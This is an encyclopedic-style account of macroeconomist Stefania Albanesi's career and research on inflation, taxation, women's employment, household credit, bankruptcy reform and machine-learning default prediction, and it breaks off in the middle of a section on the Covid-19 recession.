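# Stefania Albanesi: career and research of a macroeconomist

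## Education, university posts and central-bank work

Stefania Albanesi is a macroeconomist who mostly studies how inflation, employment, growth and government policy affect different people. She holds the Philip K. Robins Endowed Chair in Economics at the University of Miami Business School, which older documents call the Miami Herbert Business School. Her profile in the school's *Endowed Chairs* lists her subjects as the causes and consequences of inequality and the distributional effects of government policies.

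Albanesi also works on household finance, the study of how households borrow, save, repay and default. She has spent much of her career studying how women's labour force participation, the share of women who are working or looking for work, has changed. In the *Biography* on her website, she lists earlier work on the politics of inflation, taxation and gender gaps in the labour market, and more recent work on debt and default around the financial crisis of 2007–09. Since 2023 she has also published on AI and employment in Europe.

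She studied in Italy and the United States and has taught as full-time faculty at five universities. Midway through her academic career, she spent just under four years as an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

### From Bocconi to Columbia

Albanesi earned a BA in economics, summa cum laude, from Bocconi University in Milan in 1996, according to her May 2022 curriculum vitae (Albanesi 2022). She went straight on to Northwestern University, near Chicago, on a university fellowship, and received an MA in 1997 and a PhD in May 2001. Two dissertation fellowships, one from the graduate school and one from the university's Alumnae Board, paid for her last year.

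Albanesi had ties to central banks well before one employed her. She was a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in June 1998, two years into graduate school. In 2000 she presented research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the International Monetary Fund and a Bank of Portugal conference.

She returned to Bocconi for her first post, as an assistant professor from September 2001 to June 2003 and a resident researcher at IGIER, the university's economic research institute. She spent most of the second year as a visiting assistant professor at New York University's Stern School of Business. In July 2003 she moved to the Fuqua School of Business at Duke University, where she taught international macroeconomics to executive MBA students and the core macroeconomics course to doctoral students. Two years later she joined Columbia University as an assistant professor,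 and she became an associate professor there in July 2007.

She stayed at Columbia until June 2012, longer than in any earlier post, though she was often elsewhere. She held a research fellowship on banking competition at the Ente Luigi Einaudi in Rome in the summer of 2007, and visited the University of Pennsylvania from September 2008 to March 2009. She spent the spring and summer of 2009 at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, as a Campbell National Fellow and Stauffer National Fellow in Public Policy. In the autumn of 2010 she was a consultant to the World Bank on maternal health and gender equity. In 2012 the Bank published her report on maternal health and fertility.

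At Columbia she taught macroeconomics to doctoral students, including the core course, and money and banking to undergraduates. In 2007, 2010 and 2011 she also taught an undergraduate course called "Women and the Labor Market: Participation, Earnings and Careers". In those years she was also writing on women's work with the economist Claudia Olivetti.

### The New York Fed

Albanesi became a senior economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in January 2012, half a year before her Columbia appointment ended. She became a research officer there in July 2013 and left in August 2015.

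The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks. The Minneapolis Fed (2022) describes its duties as taking part in national monetary policy, supervising banks, and providing payment services to financial institutions and the government. Reserve Banks also employ research economists, who advise on policy and do their own research. Horwich (2023), interviewing Andrea Raffo, the director of research at Minneapolis, counts local knowledge as an essential part of what that bank's economists bring to policymaking. Reserve Bank economists publish their own research much as professors do, but teach far less. Albanesi's CV lists only one course between January 2012 and August 2015, on social insurance, in Vienna.

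Only the research side of this work is publicly documented. Her entry in RePEc, a bibliographic database of economics, includes four New York Fed staff reports, a series for research by the bank's economists. The first, from 2013, was about the gap between men's and women's unemployment. The other three, from 2015, covered top executives' pay, medical progress and gender roles, and insolvency after the 2005 reform of US bankruptcy law. None of the four is about interest rates or bank supervision, so she seems to have had considerable freedom to choose her topics.

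Three of the four reports continued projects from her Columbia years. The fourth, the insolvency paper with Jaromir Nosal, was new. Its first version dates from July 2014, and it is the earliest study of household debt on her CV. She therefore turned to household finance while at the New York Fed and kept working on it after returning to a university.

### Pittsburgh and the European central banks

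That return began at Ohio State University, where she was a visiting associate professor from September 2015 to July 2016 and taught the core doctoral course in macroeconomic theory. In August 2016 she became professor of economics at the University of Pittsburgh. Hou's profile of her from that period, in *Faculty Spotlight*, describes two strands of her research, one on why households borrow and default and the other on how changes in women's labour force participation affect business cycles.

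Her teaching shifted in the same direction. In 2018 and 2020 she taught Pittsburgh undergraduates an advanced course on consumer credit, and in 2018 and 2019 she taught doctoral students about household credit and the economics of the family. Her CV lists eight selected doctoral students, four of whom (Maria Prados, Jiyeon Kim, Domonkos Vamossy and Ning Zhang) are also her co-authors. She and Vamossy used deep learning, a form of machine learning, to predict which borrowers would default. The first version of their paper on this is from May 2018, about five years before AI became a subject of her research.

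Albanesi held several short appointments during her years at Pittsburgh. She was a visiting professor at Princeton University in October and November of both 2016 and 2017, teaching a doctoral course on public finance. In May and December 2018 she was a visiting professor at the Austrian National Bank, and during the second visit she also taught a course on monetary policy and housing markets at the University of Vienna. From May to July 2019 she held a Wim Duisenberg research fellowship, named after the first president of the European Central Bank (ECB), at the ECB in Frankfurt. In 2023 the ECB and the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, each published her paper on new technologies and jobs in Europe as a working paper.

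The pandemic brought her work to a wider public. Women lost more jobs than men in the 2020 recession, the reverse of the usual pattern in the United States, and she had been studying women's employment over the business cycle for several years. According to Hou, major news outlets reported her findings. On 16 March 2022 she appeared before the Budget Committee of the US House of Representatives at a hearing on women in the post-pandemic economy. Her *Written Testimony* (Albanesi 2022) explained how the 2020 recession differed from earlier ones.

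### Minneapolis and Miami

In May 2022 the Minneapolis Fed named Albanesi as one of 16 visiting scholars for 2022–23 at its Opportunity & Inclusive Growth Institute. The bank founded the institute in 2017 to study how more Americans could participate fully in the economy. Visiting scholars work in residence for either three months or a nine-month academic year. The institute's working paper series includes two of her later papers, one from 2024 on technology and jobs in Europe and one from 2025 on women's employment and business cycles.

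She most likely moved from Pittsburgh to Miami between the autumn of 2022 and some point in 2023. Her CV of May 2022 lists her at Pittsburgh, as does the list of scholars in that autumn's issue of the institute's magazine, the Minneapolis Fed's *For All* (2022). The magazine's list is some evidence that she was still there, because its editors had updated it since May to show one scholar's new rank at the University of Chicago and another's change of employer. In 2023 Miami's economics department issued "New Technologies and Jobs in Europe" under her name as working paper 2023-01.

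The chair Albanesi now holds at Miami was announced in April 2021, shortly before she arrived. It is named after Philip K. Robins, who taught labour economics, spent 39 years at the university and ran the economics department from 1988 to 1997. According to the University of Miami's *Esteemed professor receives prestigious honor as the name of the new Chair* (2021), his family endowed the chair when he retired, and the Knight Foundation matched their gift. The money pays for research and helps the school to attract and keep senior economists. The first holder was Manuel Santos, who then headed the department. The school's list of chair holders gives no dates, so Albanesi could have been appointed to the chair at any time between her arrival and 2026.

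### Research networks, journals and grants

For most of her career, Albanesi has also belonged to two important networks in academic economics. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, appoints economists as affiliates and issues their working papers, which circulate for comment before journals publish them. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), in London, has a similar role in Europe. Affiliates remain employed by their universities and gain access to the network's meetings and paper series.

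Those series let other economists read and cite research during the years it can take a journal to publish it. Albanesi's paper on women's employment and business cycles had a first version in June 2017. The NBER and CEPR both issued it as a working paper in March 2019, more than six years before the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published it in October 2025.

Albanesi was a Research Affiliate at CEPR from 2002 to 2008 and has been a Research Fellow there since 2009. In 2005, the year she arrived at Columbia, the NBER made her a Faculty Research Fellow, its rank for younger academics, in its programmes on economic fluctuations and growth and on public economics. That appointment ended in 2012, the year she left Columbia for the New York Fed. She returned to the NBER in May 2017, by then at Pittsburgh, with the senior rank of Research Associate, in the fluctuations and growth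 programme only.

She has also kept research ties to Italy. In 2015 she became a research associate of CHILD at the Collegio Carlo Alberto and a non-resident researcher in the Dondena Gender Initiative at Bocconi. Bocconi University's page *Stefania Albanesi* still lists her among the people of its gender research lab after her move to Miami.

Albanesi became co-editor of *LABOUR: Review of Labour Economics and Industrial Relations* in November 2010, associate editor of the *Journal of Economic Theory* in June 2013 and associate editor of the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in September 2016. She still held all three positions in May 2022. She was also an associate editor of *Macroeconomic Dynamics* from July 2013 to October 2016. The *American Economic Review* gave her an award for excellence in refereeing for 2007–08.

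The National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, has supported her five times.

| Years | Project |
|---|---|
| 2006–08 | Optimal taxation of entrepreneurial capital and financial assets with private information |
| 2006–08 | Understanding the gender gap in earnings (with Claudia Olivetti) |
| 2008–10 | Motherhood and medicine: health, fertility and women's work in historical perspective |
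| 2018–20 | The 2007–09 housing crisis: causes, policy responses and long-term implications |
| 2020–22 | Improving the allocation of consumer credit with machine learning |

The NBER names her as principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the project, on both the 2020 grant and the grant on the housing crisis. The fourth grant began eight years after the third ended, and the subjects changed substantially. The earlier projects deal with taxes and with women's work and health, and the theoretical work on taxation needed no new data on individuals. The two later projects are about borrowers and use large files of individual credit records.

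## Research with economic models: inflation, taxes and women's work

Most of the papers Albanesi published in her first fifteen years as an academic use economic models, and she still writes such papers. A macroeconomic model is a set of equations describing how households, firms and governments make choices, and how those choices together determine prices, employment and output. Some of her models are purely theoretical and show what follows from stated assumptions, for example that a central bank that cannot commit to future policy can get stuck with high inflation.

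Other models are quantitative. Economists calibrate such a model by choosing its numbers so that it reproduces the data for a starting year. They then change one input, such as the health risks of childbirth, and compare the model's path with what happened. They usually report the share of a trend that the mechanism accounts for. A share of half means that the mechanism could have produced half the change if the model's assumptions hold. Something left out of the model could have had the same effect, and shares from different models need not add up to 100 per cent.

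### Expectations, cash and inflation

Albanesi's early work on monetary policy is about the time consistency problem. A policy is time-inconsistent if the government will want to abandon it once people have acted on it. Suppose a central bank promises 2 per cent inflation and workers accept pay rises of 2 per cent. With wages fixed for the year, the bank can raise employment by letting prices rise 5 per cent, because labour is then cheaper for firms. Workers who expect this ask for 5 per cent at the start. Inflation ends up at 5 per cent, and employment is no higher than if the bank had kept its promise.

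Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, and later Robert Barro and David Gordon, wrote the classic analyses of this problem. In their models, inflation varies because the underlying economy varies. In slides for *Expectation Traps and Monetary Policy*, Albanesi, V. V. Chari and Lawrence Christiano raise the possibility that inflation varies because expectations do. Chari was at the University of Minnesota and Christiano at Northwestern.

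*Expectation Traps and Monetary Policy* (2003) describes how expectations about inflation can be self-fulfilling. People who expect high inflation protect themselves against it. For example, firms that must set prices in advance set them high. The central bank can then supply enough money to support those prices, or hold back and let sales and jobs fall. Even a bank that cares only about the public's welfare may choose to supply the money, which produces the high inflation people expected. Expectations of low inflation can be self-fulfilling in the same way, so the same economy can have either outcome. If the bank can commit to a policy beforehand, there is only one outcome, with low inflation on average. The three economists concluded that institutions that promote commitment can stop episodes of high inflation from recurring.

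The trap does not arise in every economy. In a 2001 version, Albanesi and colleagues found it in a large class of models, but the result depended heavily on money demand, or how much cash people want to hold at different inflation rates. The 2002 version reports support from cross-country evidence. The idea is hard to test, though, because a model with several possible outcomes does not predict which one a country will get or when it will switch. A sudden jump in inflation could reflect a change in expectations or an unmeasured change in the economy.

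In "Inflation and Inequality", published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2007, Albanesi attributed the tendency of countries with more unequal incomes to have higher inflation to political conflict. RePEc lists a first version from 2001, the year she finished her doctorate. Inflation hurts poorer households more because they make more of their purchases with cash, which loses value as prices rise. In the model, richer and poorer households bargain over the government's use of taxes and inflation to raise money. Poorer households have more to lose from inflation if the two sides fail to agree, which weakens their bargaining position. A wider income gap weakens it further, so more inequality leads to more inflation. The correlation alone cannot establish this explanation, since inflation may itself widen inequality and weak government may cause both.

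### Taxes when skills are private information

Governments would like to tax people according to what they are able to earn, but they can observe only what people actually earn. On a tax return, a surgeon who cuts her hours looks like someone with a less valuable skill. If taxes on high earners are too heavy, skilled people will work less and pay the lower rate. This limits how much a government can redistribute.

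The problem is harder when skills change over a lifetime and people can save. The best policy in theory would depend on each person's whole history of earnings, which would be too complex for any tax office to administer. In "Dynamic Optimal Taxation with Private Information" (2006), Albanesi and the economist Christopher Sleet showed that a tax based only on a person's current wealth and labour income can achieve the same result, because wealth carries enough information about the past. The taxes on wealth and income must be set together, because the right tax on earnings depends on how much wealth a person has.

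This simplicity depends on the assumption that a person's skill this year doesn't help predict their skill next year. In reality skills last, so a highly paid engineer will probably be highly paid again. Albanesi and Sleet were aware of this limitation, and RePEc lists a 2004 conference paper of theirs on persistent private information.

Albanesi's 2012 paper with Roc Armenter, "Intertemporal Distortions in the Second Best", is about whether a government should tax saving permanently. Such a tax does more damage the longer people save, because its effect compounds. At a 5 per cent return, one dollar grows to $4.32 in 30 years, but to only $2.43 if a tax takes two-fifths of the return each year.

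Albanesi and Armenter gave a general condition under which taxes on saving should be temporary. If the government can eventually reach an economy free of distortions, perhaps by building up enough assets early to pay for later spending, then the best policy also phases out distortions to saving in the long run. The result still allows taxes on saving in the early years, and permanent ones where the government cannot reach such an economy.

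### Maternal health and the rise in married women's work

Between 1930 and 1960, many more American married women went out to work, and they also had more children. This is odd, since women with more children usually do less paid work. Among white married women aged 25 to 34, the share in the labour force rose from about 12 per cent to 26.7 per cent. The fertility rate rose from 2.1 children per woman in 1936 to 3.7 around 1960.

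Albanesi and Olivetti (2015), in *Gender Roles and Medical Progress*, argued that safer childbirth made both possible. In 1920 one mother died for every 125 live births, and for each death an estimated twenty others suffered some disability, often for years. Maternal deaths then fell from 673 per 100,000 live births in 1930 to 37 in 1960, thanks to antibiotics, better hospital practice and prenatal care. Albanesi and Olivetti combined death and illness into a single measure of healthy time lost, and estimated that a woman lost 1.1 years per pregnancy in 1930 and one month in 1960. Infant formula also became much cheaper, which freed mothers from constant nursing.

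In the model, married couples choose how many children to have and whether the wife works, and women decide before marriage how much to invest in their skills. When births are safer, having children takes less of a woman's time and she is more likely to work, so she gains more from education. Albanesi and Olivetti calibrated the model to 1930, then entered historical data on maternal health and infant formula prices. Improved maternal health accounted for about half of the rise in married women's labor force participation and about half of the rise in fertility.

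The model is less accurate on timing. It predicts too much growth in participation in 1940 and 1950 and too little after 1960, and it misses the sharp fall in births after 1960. Albanesi and Olivetti attribute this to factors they left out. Many employers refused to hire married women in the early years, and the contraceptive pill and changing attitudes helped women later. The health measure is also partly an estimate, because they extrapolated the decline in illness from the decline in deaths.

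Other economists have credited household appliances, the pill, or the growth of jobs that need intellectual rather than physical skills. Albanesi and Olivetti replied that appliances and the pill spread too late to explain changes that began in the 1930s. In a separate study of US states that did not depend on the model, they also found that births rose most where maternal deaths had fallen most.

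### The gender unemployment gap

Until the early 1980s, American women were more likely than men to be unemployed. After 1983 the gap disappeared, except in recessions, when men's unemployment rose above women's. In *The Gender Unemployment Gap* (2017), Albanesi and Ayşegül Şahin, then an economist at the New York Fed, first checked whether the gap had closed because women had become more like men in age, education or industry. When they recalculated women's unemployment using men's mix of ages, education or industries, the long-run trend hardly changed.

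They looked instead at labour force attachment, or how firmly people stay in work or keep looking for it. Women's participation rose from 43 per cent in 1970 to 60 per cent in 2000, while men's fell from 80 to 75 per cent. In the model, people move between having a job, looking for one and staying out of the labour force. Stronger attachment makes someone who loses a job more likely to keep searching, and so to count as unemployed, but it also makes people leave jobs less often. The second effect is larger, so women's unemployment falls as they become more attached.

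Albanesi and Şahin set the model to match 1978 and then changed its inputs to those of 1996. The model reproduced almost all of the convergence in unemployment rates, but that result also reflects changes in skills, pay and job losses. Attachment alone accounted for almost half of the convergence. The abstract of the published version (2018) attributes "most" of the closing of the gap to attachment, but "almost half" is the safer figure because it comes from the description of the calculation itself.

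Part of the remainder came from job losses. Women lost jobs at a higher rate than men in 1978 and at a lower rate in 1996, so the result depends on the years chosen. Albanesi and Şahin attributed the reversal to the business cycle. In data for 19 rich countries, they also found that unemployment gaps were smaller where participation gaps were smaller. Men hold most jobs in construction and manufacturing, and differences in the industries where men and women worked explained more than half of the unemployment gap in the three most recent downturns they studied.

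### Women's employment and the business cycle

Albanesi then extended this work from unemployment rates to the whole economy. In slides on the Banco de España's website, she argued that the rise in women's labor force participation had made recessions shallower and recoveries stronger. She developed the argument over several drafts and published it as *Changing Business Cycles* (2025).

Albanesi's research on women's work mainly concerns two puzzles. One is the Great Moderation, the period from about 1983 to 2007 when US growth and inflation became much steadier. The other is the jobless recoveries since 1991, in which output recovered after a recession but employment did not. McKay (2025), in *How women's labor has shaped the U.S. economy*, reports that Albanesi was struck that the economy became steadier while women were entering the labour force, and that recoveries became jobless when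 their participation levelled off.

Official statistics did not give hours and wages for each sex over the whole period, so Albanesi built her own series from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. In her March 2019 draft, women's paid hours per head rose from 39 per cent of men's in 1969 to 67 per cent in 1993, then grew much more slowly.

Men's employment had been slow to recover after recessions, a pattern known as a jobless recovery, since at least the 1970s. Women's hours kept growing through the recessions of 1970, 1974–75 and 1981–82 and grew strongly afterwards, which hid the slow recovery among men. By 2001, women's hours were falling in recessions too.

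To measure the effect, Albanesi kept men's hours as they were but replaced the growth in women's hours in the three later cycles with the average from the three earlier ones. With this change, total hours in the 2001 cycle would have fallen by 3 percentage points less and then grown by 3 points more. According to the American Economic Association's *Gender and the macroeconomy* (2025), a summary of the published article, the change in women's employment accounts for most of the missing jobs in the recoveries of 1991 and 2001, and about half in the recovery after 2007–09.

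The usual explanation is that firms used recessions to automate work or move it abroad. According to McKay, Albanesi answers that former factory workers should then have stayed unemployed longer than other people, and they did not. This is good evidence against the explanation as it applies to factories, but weaker evidence against automation in offices as a cause. Masao Fukui, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson offer a third explanation. Like Albanesi, they connect slow recoveries with the levelling off of women's participation, but her draft notes that they emphasise a wealth effect, in which husbands can afford to work less when their wives earn more. In her own simulations, this effect on men's hours is small.

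**The Great Moderation.** To study this, Albanesi needed a full model of the economy. Standard models add men's and women's hours together as if they were the same thing. Hers combines them in this way:

L = [ω_f (a × H_f)^ρ + ω_m (H_m)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is the total labour that firms use, H_f and H_m are women's and men's hours relative to their normal levels, and a is women's productivity relative to men's. The weights ω_f and ω_m are women's and men's shares of labour income, 0.375 and 0.625 in the 2019 draft. ρ sets how easily firms can replace one group with the other. Its value in the draft is about 0.77, and a value of 1 would make the two groups perfect substitutes. In the model, women's hours respond three times as strongly to wages as men's.

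Albanesi inferred relative productivity and women's reluctance to take paid work from hours and wages, because neither can be observed directly. The rise in women's work is therefore an input to the model, which measures the effects of that rise but does not explain why it happened.

The main finding is that women's labour supply dampens the business cycle. When husbands lose work or fear losing it, wives are less likely to quit and may work more. Women also tend to work in steadier industries. McKay notes that in 1995 women made up 77 per cent of workers in private education and health services, while men made up 87 per cent of those in construction. As women's share of all hours grew, total hours became steadier.

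Many economists had attributed the Great Moderation to smaller technology shocks, or unexpected changes in productivity. A model without gender differences leads to the same conclusion. When Albanesi included gender differences, the shocks no longer shrank. They grew in the 2019 draft and, according to the AEA summary, stayed about the same size in the published version. The estimate evidently depends on details of the model, but neither version supports the older explanation.

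Albanesi's model has no central bank, so it cannot test whether better monetary policy by the Federal Reserve deserves some of the credit. In the University of Miami's *Miami Herbert study shows women's employment key driver of US economic growth* (2025), she called the earlier explanations "not incorrect; they were just incomplete".

**Productivity.** In the same article, women's rising participation and education accounted for 30 per cent of the growth between 1969 and 2017 in total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital together. The effect on output per hour was negative at first, because many women who entered work in the 1970s were young and had less schooling and experience than men. In the 2019 draft, growth in output per hour from 1978 to the mid-1990s would have been about half a percentage point a year higher without women's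 contribution. After 2002 it would have been about half a point lower, because women had by then gained education and experience and their hours were no longer growing fast.

Albanesi also simulated the years after 1993 with women's hours growing as fast as they had from 1969 to 1992. According to the AEA summary, total hours would have fallen by about 33 per cent less in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. McKay says they would have fallen only half as much. The 2019 draft supports both figures. It gives one third for the two recessions, but its detailed results for 2007–09 show total hours falling by about 5 per cent instead of more than 10. Men's wages would also have been higher, because in the model men produce more when they work alongside more women.

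Women's hours were already two-thirds of men's in 1993, and another 25 years of growth at the old rate would have brought them level with men's or above. The simulation is therefore unrealistic as an estimate of what the United States could have achieved, but it is a good way to measure how much the earlier growth had contributed.

In separate work, Albanesi has studied why women's participation in the labor force stopped rising. She and Maria Prados traced the change mainly to women with college degrees and women married to high earners. They identified the sharp rise in top male incomes in the 1990s as a main reason fewer of these women worked. She has since returned to the subject in a 2026 working paper, "Inflexibility and the Stalled Progress of American Women in the Labor Market", listed on EconPapers' *Details about Stefania Albanesi*.

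## Research with credit and employment records

Since about 2014, Albanesi has also worked with large sets of individual records. Most come from credit bureaus, which track what Americans borrow and whether they pay on time. The bureaus' files follow millions of people from quarter to quarter, so they are a good guide to who borrowed and who defaulted. They don't include income or occupation, though, and researchers usually have to infer why someone stopped paying.

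### Who borrowed before the financial crisis

The usual account of the 2007–09 crisis centres on subprime lending, or loans to people with poor credit records. In an influential 2009 paper supporting this account, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that debt had grown fastest in US zip codes with many subprime borrowers, even though incomes there had grown slowly. They concluded that lenders had become more willing to lend to risky borrowers, whose defaults then set off the housing crisis.

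In *Credit Growth and the Financial Crisis* (2017), Albanesi, De Giorgi and Nosal challenged this account. They used the New York Fed's Consumer Credit Panel, a random 5 per cent sample of people with a file at the credit bureau Equifax. Their main analysis covers about 2.5 million people per quarter from 1999 to 2013. The panel includes Equifax's credit score, which runs from 280 to 850 and ranks people by their risk of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. People with scores below 660 count as subprime.

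The disagreement is largely about when to measure credit scores. Mian and Sufi used scores from 1996 and 1997, well before the boom. When Albanesi and her co-authors ranked people by their 1999 scores, they also found that mortgage debt grew fastest among people with the lowest scores. But 44 per cent of the people in the lowest-scoring quarter were under 35, compared with 5 per cent in the highest.

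Young people tend to have low credit scores partly because their credit histories are short. Over the next decade many of them earn more, buy a home and build a better record. Scores rise by about 40 points on average between the ages of 25 and 35. A 25-year-old with a score of 640 in 1999 counted as subprime, but could well have been a prime borrower when she took out a mortgage at 32.

Albanesi and her co-authors therefore ranked people by a recent score, close to what a lender would have seen. The pattern changed considerably.

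| Quarter of credit scores | Growth in mortgage debt per person, 2001–07, by 1999 score | Rise in mortgage debt per person, 2001–06, by recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 146% | $8,478 |
| Second | 121% | $27,608 |
| Third | 74% | $28,538 |
| Highest | 20% | $20,063 |

The two columns are not fully comparable, because percentage increases look large for people who start with little debt. The share of people with a mortgage avoids this problem. When people are grouped by recent credit score, that share stayed flat in the lowest quarter during the boom and rose by about 10 percentage points in the two middle quarters. The paper's description of low-score borrowing as "virtually constant" is still too strong, because that borrowing rose by more than $8,000 per person.

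Defaults also shifted toward borrowers with higher credit scores. The lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers accounted for 73 per cent of new foreclosures during the boom but 39 per cent in early 2009, while the second-lowest quarter's share rose from 21 to 38 per cent. The second-lowest quarter starts at a score of 615, so it includes some subprime borrowers.

Mortgage debt per person did grow faster in the zip codes with the most subprime borrowers, as Mian and Sufi found. It rose by 77 per cent there and by 58 per cent in the zip codes with the fewest. Within every group of zip codes, however, prime borrowers' debt grew faster than subprime borrowers' debt. The areas with many subprime borrowers also had younger residents, and Albanesi and colleagues attributed 84 per cent of the difference in growth between the two extremes to age. Residents there also had less education, and less educated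 workers lose more jobs in any recession. This could explain why these areas suffered so badly after 2007, regardless of their debts.

People with good credit records rarely default, and the paper uses property investors to explain why so many did. It defines investors as people with two or more first mortgages. An investor who stops paying on a rental property doesn't lose her own home, and if she is betting on rising prices, she has good reason to borrow as much as she can. Among people in the top two quarters of credit scores, investors' share of foreclosures rose from about 20 to 60 per cent.

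The paper goes further and attributes the rise in mortgage delinquencies "virtually exclusively" to investors, which its own calculations don't support. If investors' delinquency rate had stayed at its 2006 level, 91 per cent of the rise in the lowest quarter would still have happened, and 63 per cent of the rise in the highest. Among people with only one mortgage, delinquency roughly doubled in the lower three quarters. Investors clearly added to the rise, especially among prime borrowers, but most of it came from other homeowners. The abstract of the published version, *Credit growth and the financial crisis* (Albanesi, DeGiorgi and Nosal, 2022), more cautiously calls ageing and investor activity "primary factors".

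Mian and Sufi (2015) had already defended their subprime account with credit bureau data in *Household Debt and Defaults from 2000 to 2010*. They ranked people by their initial credit scores and found that the bottom 40 per cent held 73 per cent of delinquent debt in 2007 and 68 per cent in 2008. The top 40 per cent never held more than 15 per cent. Both sets of findings can be correct, since many people who began with low scores had middling scores by the time of the crisis.

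Mian and Sufi set out their wider theory, the credit supply view, in another paper with the same main title, *Household Debt and Defaults from 2000 to 2010*. They argue that lending expanded from 2002 to 2005 for reasons unrelated to any improvement in the economy, and that this expansion set off the boom and the later defaults.

While house prices are rising, homeowners who are short of money can borrow against their homes to keep up their payments. This keeps their credit scores high, so recent scores make them look safer than they are. A score from before the boom avoids this problem, but it does not distinguish risky borrowers from young ones.

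Other evidence counts against the idea that poorer borrowers mainly drove the boom. In *Cross-Sectional Patterns of Mortgage Debt during the Housing Boom*, Christopher Foote, Lara Loewenstein and Paul Willen used a separate survey of household finances, which showed that debt grew by about 73 per cent in the bottom fifth of incomes and 85 per cent in the top fifth from 2001 to 2007. Adelino, Schoar and Severino describe an alternative in which lending grew because people expected house prices to keep rising. That would help to explain why borrowing increased at most levels of income.

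The credit files are strong evidence of who held the debt and who stopped paying, but much weaker evidence of what caused the boom, because every loan needs both a willing lender and a willing borrower. They also don't establish what started the crisis. New delinquencies peaked in mid-2007 among borrowers in the lowest quarter of credit scores and in early 2009 among those in the second-lowest, so subprime defaults could have started the crisis even if borrowers with better scores accounted for more of the later increase. In a VoxEU column, Albanesi and her co-authors suggested that tighter limits on subprime loans may be misguided because these borrowers contributed little to the boom and bust, but that advice depends on subprime defaults not having triggered the crisis.

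### Bankruptcy after the 2005 reform

Americans who cannot pay their debts can file for two main kinds of personal bankruptcy. Under Chapter 7, they give up any assets above a protected amount, and the court cancels most debts that are not secured by property. Under Chapter 13, they keep their assets and follow a repayment plan for three to five years.

*Insolvency after the 2005 Bankruptcy Reform* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that bankruptcy rates rose steadily after Congress passed the Bankruptcy Act of 1978. In 2005 Congress made filing harder with a law that added an income test for Chapter 7 and compulsory credit counselling. The law's paperwork also pushed up lawyers' fees. Supporters hoped that people who could afford to repay would do so.

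Albanesi and Nosal (2015) used credit reports to follow people from the start of a spell of financial distress. They estimated how likely these people were to file for bankruptcy or catch up on their debts in the next quarter, and how this had changed since 2002. They allowed for differences in economic conditions and regulations between court districts.

Moves from new insolvency into Chapter 7 fell by about 40 per cent immediately after the reform, and were more than 60 per cent below their earlier level by 2011–12. Moves into Chapter 13 did not change, so the reform did not shift people from one kind of bankruptcy to the other. Instead, more people stayed insolvent, and for longer. Foreclosures also rose, without a matching increase in people catching up on their payments.

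Insolvent people who did not file for bankruptcy had lower credit scores afterwards and less access to new credit than people who did. Although the income test was aimed at people who earned more, filings fell most among people with low incomes, probably because they could not afford the higher cost of filing.

The law took effect across the country in October 2005, so there were no unaffected states to compare with. Many people rushed to file before the deadline, which probably exaggerated the immediate drop in filings. But that rush can't explain why filings were still low six years later, even though the financial crisis should have pushed them up. The evidence that the reform reduced bankruptcy is therefore strong, but the evidence that it increased insolvency and foreclosure is weaker because the crisis would have raised both anyway.

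### Predicting default with machine learning

Albanesi's work on the crisis relied on commercial credit scores. She and Domonkos Vamossy then tried to build a better score. In *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), they used deep learning, in which a computer passes data through many layers of simple calculations and adjusts those calculations until its predictions fit past cases. This method can find combinations of warning signs that nobody specified in advance.

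The model uses the same kind of information as conventional scores, such as balances, credit limits and missed payments, from files at the credit bureau Experian. It also follows US restrictions on credit scoring, which rule out inputs such as race, sex, age and address. It predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. The final version combines deep learning with boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

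The model ranked individual borrowers by risk better than a conventional credit score did. It also tracked changes in the overall default rate and could score anyone with at least some credit history. Albanesi and Vamossy estimated that it would save lenders 1 to 9 per cent compared with logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Some consumers would save up to $1,465 a year in interest.

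Lenders need to explain why they turned someone down, which is difficult with a model this complex. Albanesi and Vamossy used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Suppose the average risk of default is 8 per cent and the model gives one borrower a risk of 12 per cent. The method might attribute three of the four extra percentage points to her large balances and one to a recent missed payment.

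Conventional scores put a lot of weight on the share of available credit that people use. In the new model, the number of open accounts and the balances on them mattered more. These are predictors and may not be causes. For example, people who expect financial trouble may open more accounts, in which case closing the accounts would not make them less likely to default.

Albanesi and Vamossy returned to the subject in *Credit Scores* (2024). They found that widely used scores put a substantial proportion of consumers in the wrong risk category, especially people with low scores. A machine-learning score would rate low-income, young and minority consumers more favourably. This suggests some of them pay too much for credit, or cannot get it, because the widely used scores overstate their risk.

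Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found a similar problem in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). A widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9 per cent less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Their measure was, in effect, the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. They attributed much of the gap to the lack of useful information in some people's credit files. Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic about what a better method can do, because theirs predicted well even with low-quality data.

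Neither of Albanesi's papers shows that a new score would get more people loans, since lenders might respond by changing their terms. Credit files also contain no outcome for loans that lenders refused, so a model has less data on people who have had little chance to borrow. In both papers, Albanesi and Vamossy used AI to measure risk and did not study its effects on workers.

### Women's jobs in the Covid-19 recession

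To study the pandemic, Albanesi and Kim (2021), in *Effects of the COVID-19 Recession on the US Labor Market*, used up-to-date survey data on employment, unemployment and participation, and on people's moves between them. They compared men's and women's employment over the last four business cycles and found that the share of people in work fell more for women than for men only in 2020.

Occupation is part of the explanation. Albanesi and Kim classified jobs by whether they could be done remotely and required close contact with others. Demand fell most for service jobs that required contact and could not be done remotely, such as waiting tables or cutting hair, and women hold many of these jobs. Earlier recessions had mainly affected male-dominated industries.

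Family is the other part of the explanation. Schools and nurseries closed, and many parents could not work without them, so Albanesi and Kim also compared people by family status. If occupation explained everything, mothers should have done about as well as other women in similar jobs.

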